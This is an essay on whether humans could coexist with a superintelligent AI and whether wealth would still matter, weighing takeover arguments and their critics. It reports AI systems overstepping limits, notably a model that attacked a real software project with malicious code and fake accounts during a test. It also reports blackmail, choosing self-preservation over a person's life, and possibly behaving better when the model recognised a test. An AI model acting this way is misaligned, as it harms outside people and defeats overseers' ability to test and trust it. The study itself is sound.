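# Whether humans can coexist with superintelligent AI, and whether wealth still matters if control of AI is decisive

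## The two questions and the terms they use

Superintelligence usually means an AI, or a group of AIs, that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including strategy and science. Nobody is known to have built one. Researchers in economics, philosophy and AI safety argue over two questions. The first is whether humans could go on living beside a superintelligence that does not share their goals. The second is whether wages, growth and ownership would still matter once one exists, or whether only control of the AI would. The answers are connected, because the division of income matters to humans only if they survive. If they do and keep some control, that division could decide how most people live.

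The second question has already come up in advice to savers. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast that people should not worry about saving for retirement over the next 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots would make goods abundant. At the end of October he repeated the point on X, writing that saving money "for the distant future is pointless". Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* points out that the January advice was conditional on his forecasts coming true. Musk also wants governments to pay citizens a "universal high income", but how they would fund it remains unclear.

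The columnist Allison Schrager had answered the January version in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), which also ran in The Straits Times as *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*. Schrager argues that if AI turns out like railways or electricity, share prices will rise, but probably not enough to make up for what Americans have failed to save. If AI speeds up invention and finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years. Schrager concedes that nobody would need a pension if AI killed everyone, but treats that case as far less likely.

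Musk and Schrager disagree about prices and incomes, but both assume that the saver's claim will be honoured, either because a treasury sends out payments or because an index fund still pays in the market. Neither considers futures in which people survive but the claim is worthless, or in which only a few people's claims are honoured, although these futures include most of the hard cases.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model a country in which foreigners own some fraction of the machines and AI services. They note that the results are the same if autonomous AI systems hold that fraction instead. In both cases, output can boom while residents' income barely changes. A government that counts on AI-led growth to pay for pensions therefore has to know who will receive the income, which a growth forecast doesn't show.

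### Superintelligence, control and takeover

Writers define superintelligence differently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They place superintelligence far above that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a stricter definition, under which individual humans and whole groups of humans are completely unable to compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. This settles part of the dispute by definition, because such an AI would win any contest with humans over land or energy. The looser wording,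 "far more capable than the best humans", leaves open whether eight billion people with armies, courts and weaker AIs could compete with a superintelligence.

Economists mostly use a different threshold, transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically essential task without human help. Such AI need not be superintelligent. A system that did every job as well as a competent worker, for less money, could replace human workers without being able to outwit a government. An AI might also become better at strategy than any military staff before there were enough robots to do physical work such as construction. The disruption to wages and the threat to human control therefore need not arrive together, and evidence that one is near is weaker evidence about the other.

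A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers, or humanity, would want. An AI could serve its makers faithfully and still serve almost everyone else badly. An indifferent AI is a misaligned AI that gives human welfare no weight, for or against. It would treat a wheat field as sunlight and soil to use, and would consider the people who eat the wheat only as a help or hindrance to its goals. Most of the arguments about coexistence concern this kind of AI, since even slight concern for humans might change the outcome.

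In this dispute, control means the power to decide how AI systems and the resources they command are used, and to enforce that decision. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it more generally as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. They draw three consequences from this definition. First, control is relative to someone, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Second, control comes in levels. A household may decide what to cook tonight but have no influence over whether the power stays on. Third, enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. This would happen if automated trading and logistics systems interfered with one another until nobody could direct food supplies.

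Takeover is a narrower term for an event or process after which AI systems hold control and humans cannot win it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, "loss of control", which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. It means that general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Only cases where regaining control is impossible could count as takeover. Takeover can also happen without force. Growiec and colleagues describe two routes by which AI could come to administer the proceeds of its own work. It could seize them, or managers could hand over the authority gradually because their competitors are doing so.

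### Four things that coexistence could mean

Coexistence, at its loosest, means that humans go on living beside a superintelligence. That covers too much to argue about. Four separate conditions hide inside it:

- Survival: people go on living, in whatever numbers.
- A secure living: people can count on more than subsistence, the income or resources a person needs to stay alive.
- Ownership: people hold assets, and whoever is strong enough to take those assets leaves them alone.
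- A say in decisions: human choices still help to settle what the AI systems do and where resources go.

The other three all require survival, but they don't build on one another in a fixed order. Someone on a generous state payment has a living but may own nothing, and a person who owns a small plot of land may still go hungry without a wage.

The horse is the usual cautionary example of how little security survival alone provides. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, takes it from a paper by Matthew Lowenstein. The number of horses grew while people needed them on farms and roads, then collapsed when machines took over the work. A working horse had survival and a living as long as it was useful. It never had property or a say, so it had nothing to fall back on when people no longer needed it.

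Humans can also keep their property while gradually losing their say in how the world is run. Growiec and colleagues sketch a "dual" economy in which AI respects human property and both sides accumulate machines. The AI side's capital grows faster, until the human share of all capital approaches zero. Even a completely successful argument that AI would respect property rights is therefore as compatible with this outcome as with a world that humans still run.

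Even in proposals for an economy that humans run, the distribution of money does not determine who has control. Milanovic compares two ways of spreading the gains from AI: give each citizen non-resellable shares in the top AI companies, or nationalise the companies and pay out the profits through a public fund. The payments could be much the same, but no outside body controls the companies under the share scheme, while the state controls them under nationalisation. Chin and colleagues summarise a similar distinction by Adam Bales between AI systems that undermine people's power to get what they want ("incapacitation") and AI systems that come to play the key role in determining humanity's future ("disenfranchisement"). People with enough to eat could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

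Some disagreements about coexistence arise because writers have different conditions in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines coexistence as a lasting arrangement in which AI activity stays open to effective correction, restriction and replacement, which is a demanding form of the fourth condition. By that standard, people who lived comfortably but could no longer switch any AI off would not be coexisting with it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a much more modest claim, that a misaligned and acquisitive AI stronger than humanity would take only some of what people produce, because it would want them to go on producing. If that is right, people would survive and perhaps have a tolerable living, but they would own only what the AI chose to leave them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records the opposing doctrine that a superintelligence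 outside human control is incompatible with human life. If that doctrine holds, all four conditions fail, but refuting it would show only that the first can still be met. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which is on the pessimists' side, also accepts that control could be lost permanently without extinction, with outcomes ranging up to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

### Wealth is a claim that somebody must honour

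A share, a pension or a title deed entitles its holder to something that other people would otherwise keep, such as part of a firm's profits, a monthly payment or the use of a field. These claims have value because other people comply with them, and the reluctant ones comply because courts and police enforce them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, applies this to superintelligence. Licences, liability and sanctions all presume that a state can compel obedience, but the control problem is the doubt whether humans could contain a system more capable than themselves. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* starts from this doubt. With no third party strong enough to restrain the AI, people and AI are in the same position as people living without a state.

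*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will persist unless a single AI system does all the economic planning. Wherever many actors trade, prices carry information between them, and even great abundance is finite, so something has to allocate it. The writer Tomas Pueyo gives an example in *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?* If enough people want a second home by the sea, they bid up the price, and the machines learn to build more coastline. This seems right about prices, but it does not show that humans will be among the bidders, since AI systems could trade with one another while every human was penniless. Pueyo explicitly assumes that AIs still serve humans, and *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* allows that there might be prices humans never see.

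So the value of wealth depends on who holds control, and three cases cover most of the ground.

The AI itself may hold control. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could reach the top of a world hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might take that place instead. Growiec and colleagues write that the AI would then set human incomes as it chose, potentially at zero. Human wealth would be whatever the AI had some reason to leave to people.

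Control of AI may instead belong to a few people, such as the heads of a government or a company whose AI obeys them. Being wealthy would then mean belonging to that group or having its favour, and everyone else would keep their assets only as long as the group found it convenient.

In the third case, control stays with broad institutions: legislatures, courts that can bind the powerful, and markets with many participants. Wealth would still mean roughly what it means now, an enforceable claim. As wages became less important, how much wealth each person held would matter more.

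That last shift is a change in the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share, the part paid to owners of assets as profit, rent and interest. In an imaginary country with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. If AI multiplies the income tenfold and the labour share drops from 60% to 5%, workers receive 50, less than before, and owners receive 950. Milanovic expects the real capital share to rise with AI, because production will use more capital per worker and profit rates are unlikely to fall far enough to cancel that out. Since the owners of AI companies are mostly well-off already, a higher capital share would increase inequality.

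The shares show who is entitled to income as long as the entitlements hold. A capital share of 95% would greatly benefit shareholders in the third case, but in the first case the AI may own the capital.

### When such AI might arrive

These questions were fairly remote a few years ago. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave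 only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues were most influenced by an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

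The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports far later dates from a panel polled in April and May. The panel forecast when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

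Definitions explain little of the gap. The panel's milestone includes a price limit and a vote, which could add some delay, but it requires less skill than the AI Futures Project's top-expert standard. Timing explains more, since the panel answered half a year before METR's estimate came out. One of the panel's forecasts also suggests it was already underestimating the pace. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. However, the AI Futures Project relies heavily on one assessment of one company and says its modelling may contain errors. The earlier dates look better supported than the panel's, though 2027 is much less certain than the claim that 2050 is too late.

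Both milestones leave out physical work, so transformative AI in the full sense would also require robots that can do that work. But the timing matters to a saver even if the forecasters disagree. A 35-year-old who plans to stop work at 67 will retire in 2058, and on the panel's own cautious figures, AI has about a 40% chance of reaching its milestone by 2050.

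## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would leave no room for humans

The best-known case against coexistence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They argue that nobody today knows how to build a safe superintelligence, not that building one is impossible. They also don't mean the title as a certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A miracle cure might save the friend, but they still consider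 extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

The argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. It comes down to four premises:

1. More resources would serve the AI's goals better. This gives the AI a reason to expand. If it is false, the AI might settle for one data centre and a power supply, and would bother humans only if they threatened those.
2. The AI gives human welfare no weight. This takes away its reason to hold back. If it is false, survival depends on how much the AI cares and about what exactly, since an AI might prefer some improved imitation of people to the people themselves.
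3. The AI would win a conflict with humanity. This turns a motive into an outcome. If it is false, an AI with the same goals has to bargain, hide or obey, and humans get more chances to notice the problem and correct it.
4. The things humans live on are useful to the AI, or humans are in its way. This connects the AI's expansion to people. If it is false, the AI can expand elsewhere and people survive through neglect, though they have no say in anything the AI does.

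If all four premises hold, humans die. The argument depends heavily on the premise that the superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare, because any net gain from using the Earth, however small, is then reason enough to use it. If it gave human welfare even slight weight, the size of the gain would matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a superintelligence's indifference to how companies train AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith summarises their argument roughly as follows: anything like current training gives an AI a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward, the world it most wants is one humans would find basically worthless, and a superintelligence is in a position to get what it most wants. Lawfare's review of their book objects that they leave three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend (alignment),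 whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### From indifference to extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans and asks what would follow. His first answer is that living things contain energy the AI could use. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from a day's sunlight, though he warns that he has not redone the calculation for years. The AI would get this energy only once, but Soares thinks that even a small early speed-up would be worth having for an AI that plans to spread through space, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach during any delay. An AI with no plans beyond the solar system would gain much less.

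One objection is that the Sun and the asteroids offer far more resources than the biosphere. Soares answers that the AI can take the forests as well as the Sun, as long as the forests hold more energy than the AI uses to collect it.

People could also die without the AI touching them. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) or take the Sun apart, and either would leave the Earth to freeze. This could happen even if nothing on Earth were worth taking, but only if the AI had the ambition and ability to build on an enormous scale. The AI could leave a gap in the collectors for the Earth and lose very little energy. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky, answers that an AI with no interest in the Earth would not give up even that little.

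Soares's remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first. He argues that killing everyone would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against a future competitor, or than monitoring billions of people who were doing their best to evade surveillance. Even an AI with modest goals would therefore have a motive to kill, because a rival could take away the little it wanted.

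But an AI strong enough to exterminate humanity could presumably take the easier step of destroying the chip factories and data centres, which would prevent anyone from building a competitor for a long time. People would be poorer and would have lost control, but most of them could still be alive. The AI would seem to have a stronger reason to kill them if it had only a narrow lead and little time, but it would also be less certain to win.

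Soares disagrees with people who find it reassuring that humans dominate cows without wiping them out. He thinks one of the big reasons people haven't taken cows apart is that nobody yet knows how to reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat well, the number of cows may collapse. A superintelligence would not lack this kind of skill, so people would need it to want them around for their own sake.

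### Why not an AI that is content with a little?

This argument assumes that the AI would keep wanting more. Many people stop working once they have enough money, and Yudkowsky gives several answers to why an AI couldn't be like them, some better than others.

One argument is that companies would keep building AIs if the first ones wanted little. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. OpenAI would count this as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen startups would continue, because an easygoing AI is not the most profitable kind anyone can make. This is a convincing reply to people who expect every superintelligence to be placid, but it doesn't show that the AIs that sell best will have limitless goals. Customers want hard tasks finished, often over months or years. As Carlsmith points out,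 it is much less clear that anybody would pay for an AI that cares what happens to all future galaxies.

Yudkowsky also argues that persistence comes with competence. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn because its general search for winning positions has that effect, not out of passion. Developers could make a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two when a win was certain, but it would be no simpler to build. By the same reasoning, a company that trains an AI on harder and harder problems will by default get one that tries harder and harder.

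His example in 2024 was o1, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had tested a preview version on a capture-the-flag security exercise, in which the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network and found that another misconfiguration had exposed the software that managed all the test machines. After briefly trying to repair the target, it started a fresh copy with an instruction to print the hidden text, and read the text from the logs. This was early evidence that training on difficult problems produces a model that looks for ways around obstacles, but not that such a model seeks resources, since it pursued nothing beyond the hidden text and used only machines that belonged to the test.

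Another argument is that a contented AI might not stay contented. An AI that only wants to reach some satisfactory level of success could do so by building a driven successor or by rewriting its own code to be more driven. Yudkowsky compares it to a very lazy person who could create tireless genies as servants, which might be the laziest thing to do. A modest goal does not by itself rule out such methods, but a contented AI might well see a relentless successor as a danger to whatever it was content with.

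The book's case depends more on its remaining claim, that some of the AI's goals would have no upper limit, than on the others. If an AI has a large mixture of preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, in which case the mixture can never be fully satisfied. The AI could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky and Soares if the AI has many preferences. If it has 100, and each independently has a 3% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95%. With only five preferences, it is about 14%.

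Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have so many goals. It could end up caring about a single odd version of "reward". *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that such accidental goals may well take little to satisfy. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, the developers can give it that score for as long as it isn't caught behaving dangerously. This might work well for an AI that still depends on its developers, but it's less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might prefer to take control of the grader and then guard it.

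Carlsmith's more important objection is that an open-ended preference gives an AI one reason to take over, which other reasons can outweigh. He lists four things that affect the decision: how satisfied the AI would be if it behaved, how averse it is to the methods a takeover would require, how much it minds failing, and how much it wants the power. An open-ended preference raises only the last. It settles the decision if taking over has practically no downside for the AI, and Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume this. Their argument about limitless goals therefore depends on the premise that the AI would win easily. The argument is much weaker for an AI only somewhat more capable than its makers.

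### Would it really be indifferent?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the evidence for the strange drives. They are not neutral, since all three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by noting that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They go through six kinds of incident that the book's online appendix offers as signs of alien motives. These include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and an update that made ChatGPT wildly flattering. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. The incidents are also rare compared with the millions of ordinary conversations people have with AI every day.

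They are right that the incidents don't show alien motives. But the argument about coexistence depends only on indifference, and a human motive can also leave no room for anyone else. In one of the incidents, an Anthropic experiment, several models chose to let a person die in a made-up scenario to preserve themselves. A superintelligence that did this for recognisably human reasons would be just as dangerous as one with alien motives.

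Their complaint about falsifiability is harder to answer. The book treats an AI's friendly behaviour as very weak evidence about its goals, because companies trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies, which might be a plot to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody selected the coworker from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. Even so, if friendly behaviour counts for almost nothing, bad behaviour shouldn't count for much either. Carlsmith makes the same criticism of people who worry about alignment, arguing that anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

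The two sides also disagree about what training can achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who want other things, such as ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reject this comparison because natural selection can only alter the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

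Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI but was giving his own views, had already defended the book on this point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. He uses evolution only to illustrate that the link between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants can be complicated. His argument from AI itself is that developers patch symptoms without understanding causes. For example, the limits they work hard to place on a model can fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

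Barnett and colleagues' example of lending at interest supports the opposing view as well as their own. Medieval merchants grew up condemning usury, yet some of them drew up contracts that earned them something very like interest. Upbringing can strongly predict what people say they value, and what they do most of the time, without determining what they will do when a great deal of money is at stake.

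The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism of the book prompted Bensinger's reply, objects on different grounds. He considers current AIs imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically so, and he expects progress to be gradual enough for each generation of AI to help align the next. He also suggests that an AI with quite alien goals could be safe to live with if it disliked risk and kept its promises, because it might then prefer a deal to a war. Such an AI could leave people alone even if it were indifferent to them.

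Bensinger answers that an AI's aversion to risk protects people only while a takeover is the riskier choice. Leaving humans in charge is also risky for the AI, because they might build another AI with fewer scruples. He expects an AI to keep its promises only while it is too weak to break them. He also doubts that AIs can be used to solve alignment, because any clever enough to do the work would probably also notice that their goals differ from ours.

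MacAskill mostly disputes how confident anyone can be in this argument. He thinks the risk of AI takeover is high, and offers 1% to 40% as an example of a reasonable range, with his own estimate towards the lower end. He accepts that today's alignment work may not be enough, but sees no good reason to be nearly sure that it will fall short, since developers might also have help from AI, get extra time and make deals with the AIs themselves. Bensinger had argued that nobody could be more than 90% confident in all the optimistic assumptions together, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. MacAskill replies that the book does not argue for a one-in-ten chance.

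MacAskill's argument seems stronger. A 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic precautions, but it isn't a reason to expect extinction. The pessimists also need all four of their premises to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four. The premises aren't independent, since an AI powerful enough to win easily is also more likely to have a use for the Earth, so the combined probability would probably be somewhat higher. It would still be well short of "overwhelmingly likely" unless each premise were close to certain.

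### An AI can hold back without caring

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, concedes more to Yudkowsky and Soares than the other critics do. He finds it quite plausible that powerful AIs will have strange motives, and he accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would produce a world of roughly no value to humans. But he denies that companies need to build AIs of that kind.

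His alternative is an AI that judges actions rather than outcomes. It does something only if the action follows its instructions, even when obeying now will lead to its being shut down, and so to less obedience later. Such an AI could give human welfare no weight and still refuse to poison a reservoir, just as a clerk who doesn't care about the customers may still refuse to falsify their accounts. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that nothing else in the AI's motives stops it from acting on its indifference.

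Rules of this sort don't have to match human ideas exactly. Carlsmith compares them to software that recognises cats in photographs. The software makes mistakes that no person would make, which suggests that it identifies cats differently from people, but it is reliable enough to use on new photographs. An AI's concept of honesty might likewise differ from the human one in some odd cases but still lead the AI to tell the truth in every case that matters.

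Carlsmith discusses two serious difficulties with this. First, an AI pursuing a goal hard will tend to find any harmful option its rules fail to cover. If it is forbidden to lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Second, the rules need the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI breaks them when enough is at stake, and if they are too strong, it becomes too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange AIs that are smarter than people to turn down chances of power. But he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work, particularly for AIs that are not yet strong enough to take over easily.

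This leads to a dispute about testing. Barnett and colleagues say that AI will pass through a long intermediate stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not others. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They argue that developers can find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Bensinger replies by comparing this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general's loyalty while he is weak is little evidence of what he will do once he can win. Gradual progress gives developers more behavior to observe, as Barnett and colleagues say, but all of it will come from AIs that are still too weak to take over.

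### What models did in 2026

The most informative observations so far came from an accident. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a capture-the-flag exercise like the one o1 had faced two years earlier, this time with access to the live internet. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and no harm resulted.

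AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI acted against real people or organisations without permission. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic also notes that the model was running without the cyber safeguards that accompany its general releases. Mythos 5 went outside the test and tried to deceive a stranger, whereas o1 had worked around a fault inside the test.

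In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, and either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

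The results show that an AI can understand what harms people and still do it, since Mythos 5 could identify the harm and went ahead anyway. Its behavior was close to what we would expect from an indifferent AI, at least while it was working on a task.

Mythos 5's bad arguments, however, suggest that it was not completely indifferent to people. The Indian Express reports that when the model was wrong about whether a target was real, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one. A model that gave people no weight would not need an excuse for harming them. One explanation is that training had given Mythos 5 some reluctance to harm people and that its pursuit of the flag got around this reluctance, much as Carlsmith fears. Another is that training had only taught it to produce acceptable-sounding reasons. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

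They provide even less evidence about limitless goals. Mythos 5 was trying to find the flag, as its testers had instructed, and nothing suggests that it sought power or resources for anything else. The premise that an AI would win a conflict also fails for this model, since one careful volunteer stopped it. Both points are consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, which concerns much stronger systems.

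The incident is a bigger problem for people who rely on steady improvement. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0% to 13% for three other models. This large difference between models suggests that developers can influence the behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, and The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 rationalised more often than less capable models from Anthropic.

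Newer models did behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Better training would give Barnett and colleagues a new example of developers finding and fixing a fault. But if the models recognised the test, their good behaviour is no better a guide to how they would act later than the good behaviour of Bensinger's general while his army is still small.

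## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

How much an AI's slight concern for humans would protect them depends on what it would have to give up to spare them. In his 2024 MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky gives a figure for the light alone.

The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares that output to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. If he spent $77 on a fancy cookie, he would do so because he wanted it, and his wealth would explain very little. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random projects at $77 each, he would fund fewer than three billion of a far larger number of possible projects.

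If somebody knew how to make an AI care about people, humanity wouldn't need much of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of everyone alive need about 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Yudkowsky's essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where several readers defended Arnault. One worked out that he has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Another thought a pension would be a fairer comparison. If you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into a giant, he would probably agree to keep paying you the $77 so that you wouldn't starve. But these replies all assume that Arnault has a motive, such as generosity or a sense of obligation, and Yudkowsky is describing an AI that has none.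 He is right that an AI that could spare humanity using few of its resources would still need some reason to do so.

### The price of sunlight

For an AI that does have a slight reason to spare humanity, $77 may be much too low. Yudkowsky's fraction measures only the light that lands on the Earth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a much larger gap, because sunlight comes from the Sun's whole disc rather than from a single point.

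*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could build such a shell by taking Mercury apart. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power from each batch of collectors to launch the next. The job would take about 31 years, with most of the material leaving Mercury in the last four. The finished collectors would be thin mirrors orbiting at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, with enough combined area to cover the whole sphere.

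The light that reaches the Earth fills a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. Mercury's distance from the Sun is 57.9 million km and the Earth's is 149.6 million km, so the shell cuts the beam 38.7% of the way along. The radius of the beam at that point is

0.613 × 695,700 km (the Sun's radius) + 0.387 × 6,371 km (the Earth's radius) ≈ 429,000 km.

A round gap of that size takes up (429,000 ÷ (2 × 57,900,000))<sup>2</sup> of the sphere, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, but it has to follow the Earth around the Sun. If the AI instead left a permanent band open all the way round, the band would take up 429,000 ÷ 57,900,000 of the sphere, or about 0.7%.

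| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits the Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | $77 |
| A gap that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | $2.3 million |
| A permanent band | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

Only about one part in 30,000 of the light passing through the moving gap would hit the Earth. Collectors farther out could catch the rest, which would bring the energy loss back down to Yudkowsky's figure, though the AI would have to build them.

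A forum post on Dyson swarms gives much smaller figures, 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the sphere for a moving gap and 4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> for a band. Both are calculated as if the Sun were a point. A moving gap of that size would be about 4,900 km across, and people on Earth would see only a speck of the Sun through it. The planet would get about one thirty-thousandth of its normal light, roughly as much as from 13 full moons. The band would let through less than 1% of the normal light, which is also too little to keep crops alive.

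Anything in free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, so the permanent band would stay empty only if another force, such as the pressure of sunlight, held the collectors in place. It would probably be easier to turn each mirror edge-on as it passed in front of the Earth, so the moving gap is the better guide to how much the AI would give up.

Even a gap of the right size might not be enough, because the shell would give off heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their collectors turn a third of the light into useful work. If the other two thirds left the shell as heat, spread evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive that heat on top of its normal sunlight and warm by tens of degrees. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied shells made of solar cells, which have to stay fairly cool to work. He found that life on Earth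 could continue only if the shell lay beyond the Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would need some way to control its temperature. A partial shell at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would produce 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. An AI that built closer in would have to aim its waste heat away from the Earth or shade the planet, and the $77 doesn't include the cost of either.

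### The cost of waiting

The missing sunlight would barely delay an AI that planned to spread to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the shell could collect enough energy in six hours or less to launch probes at every galaxy within their range, each carrying a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. Leaving the permanent band open would add less than three minutes to that time.

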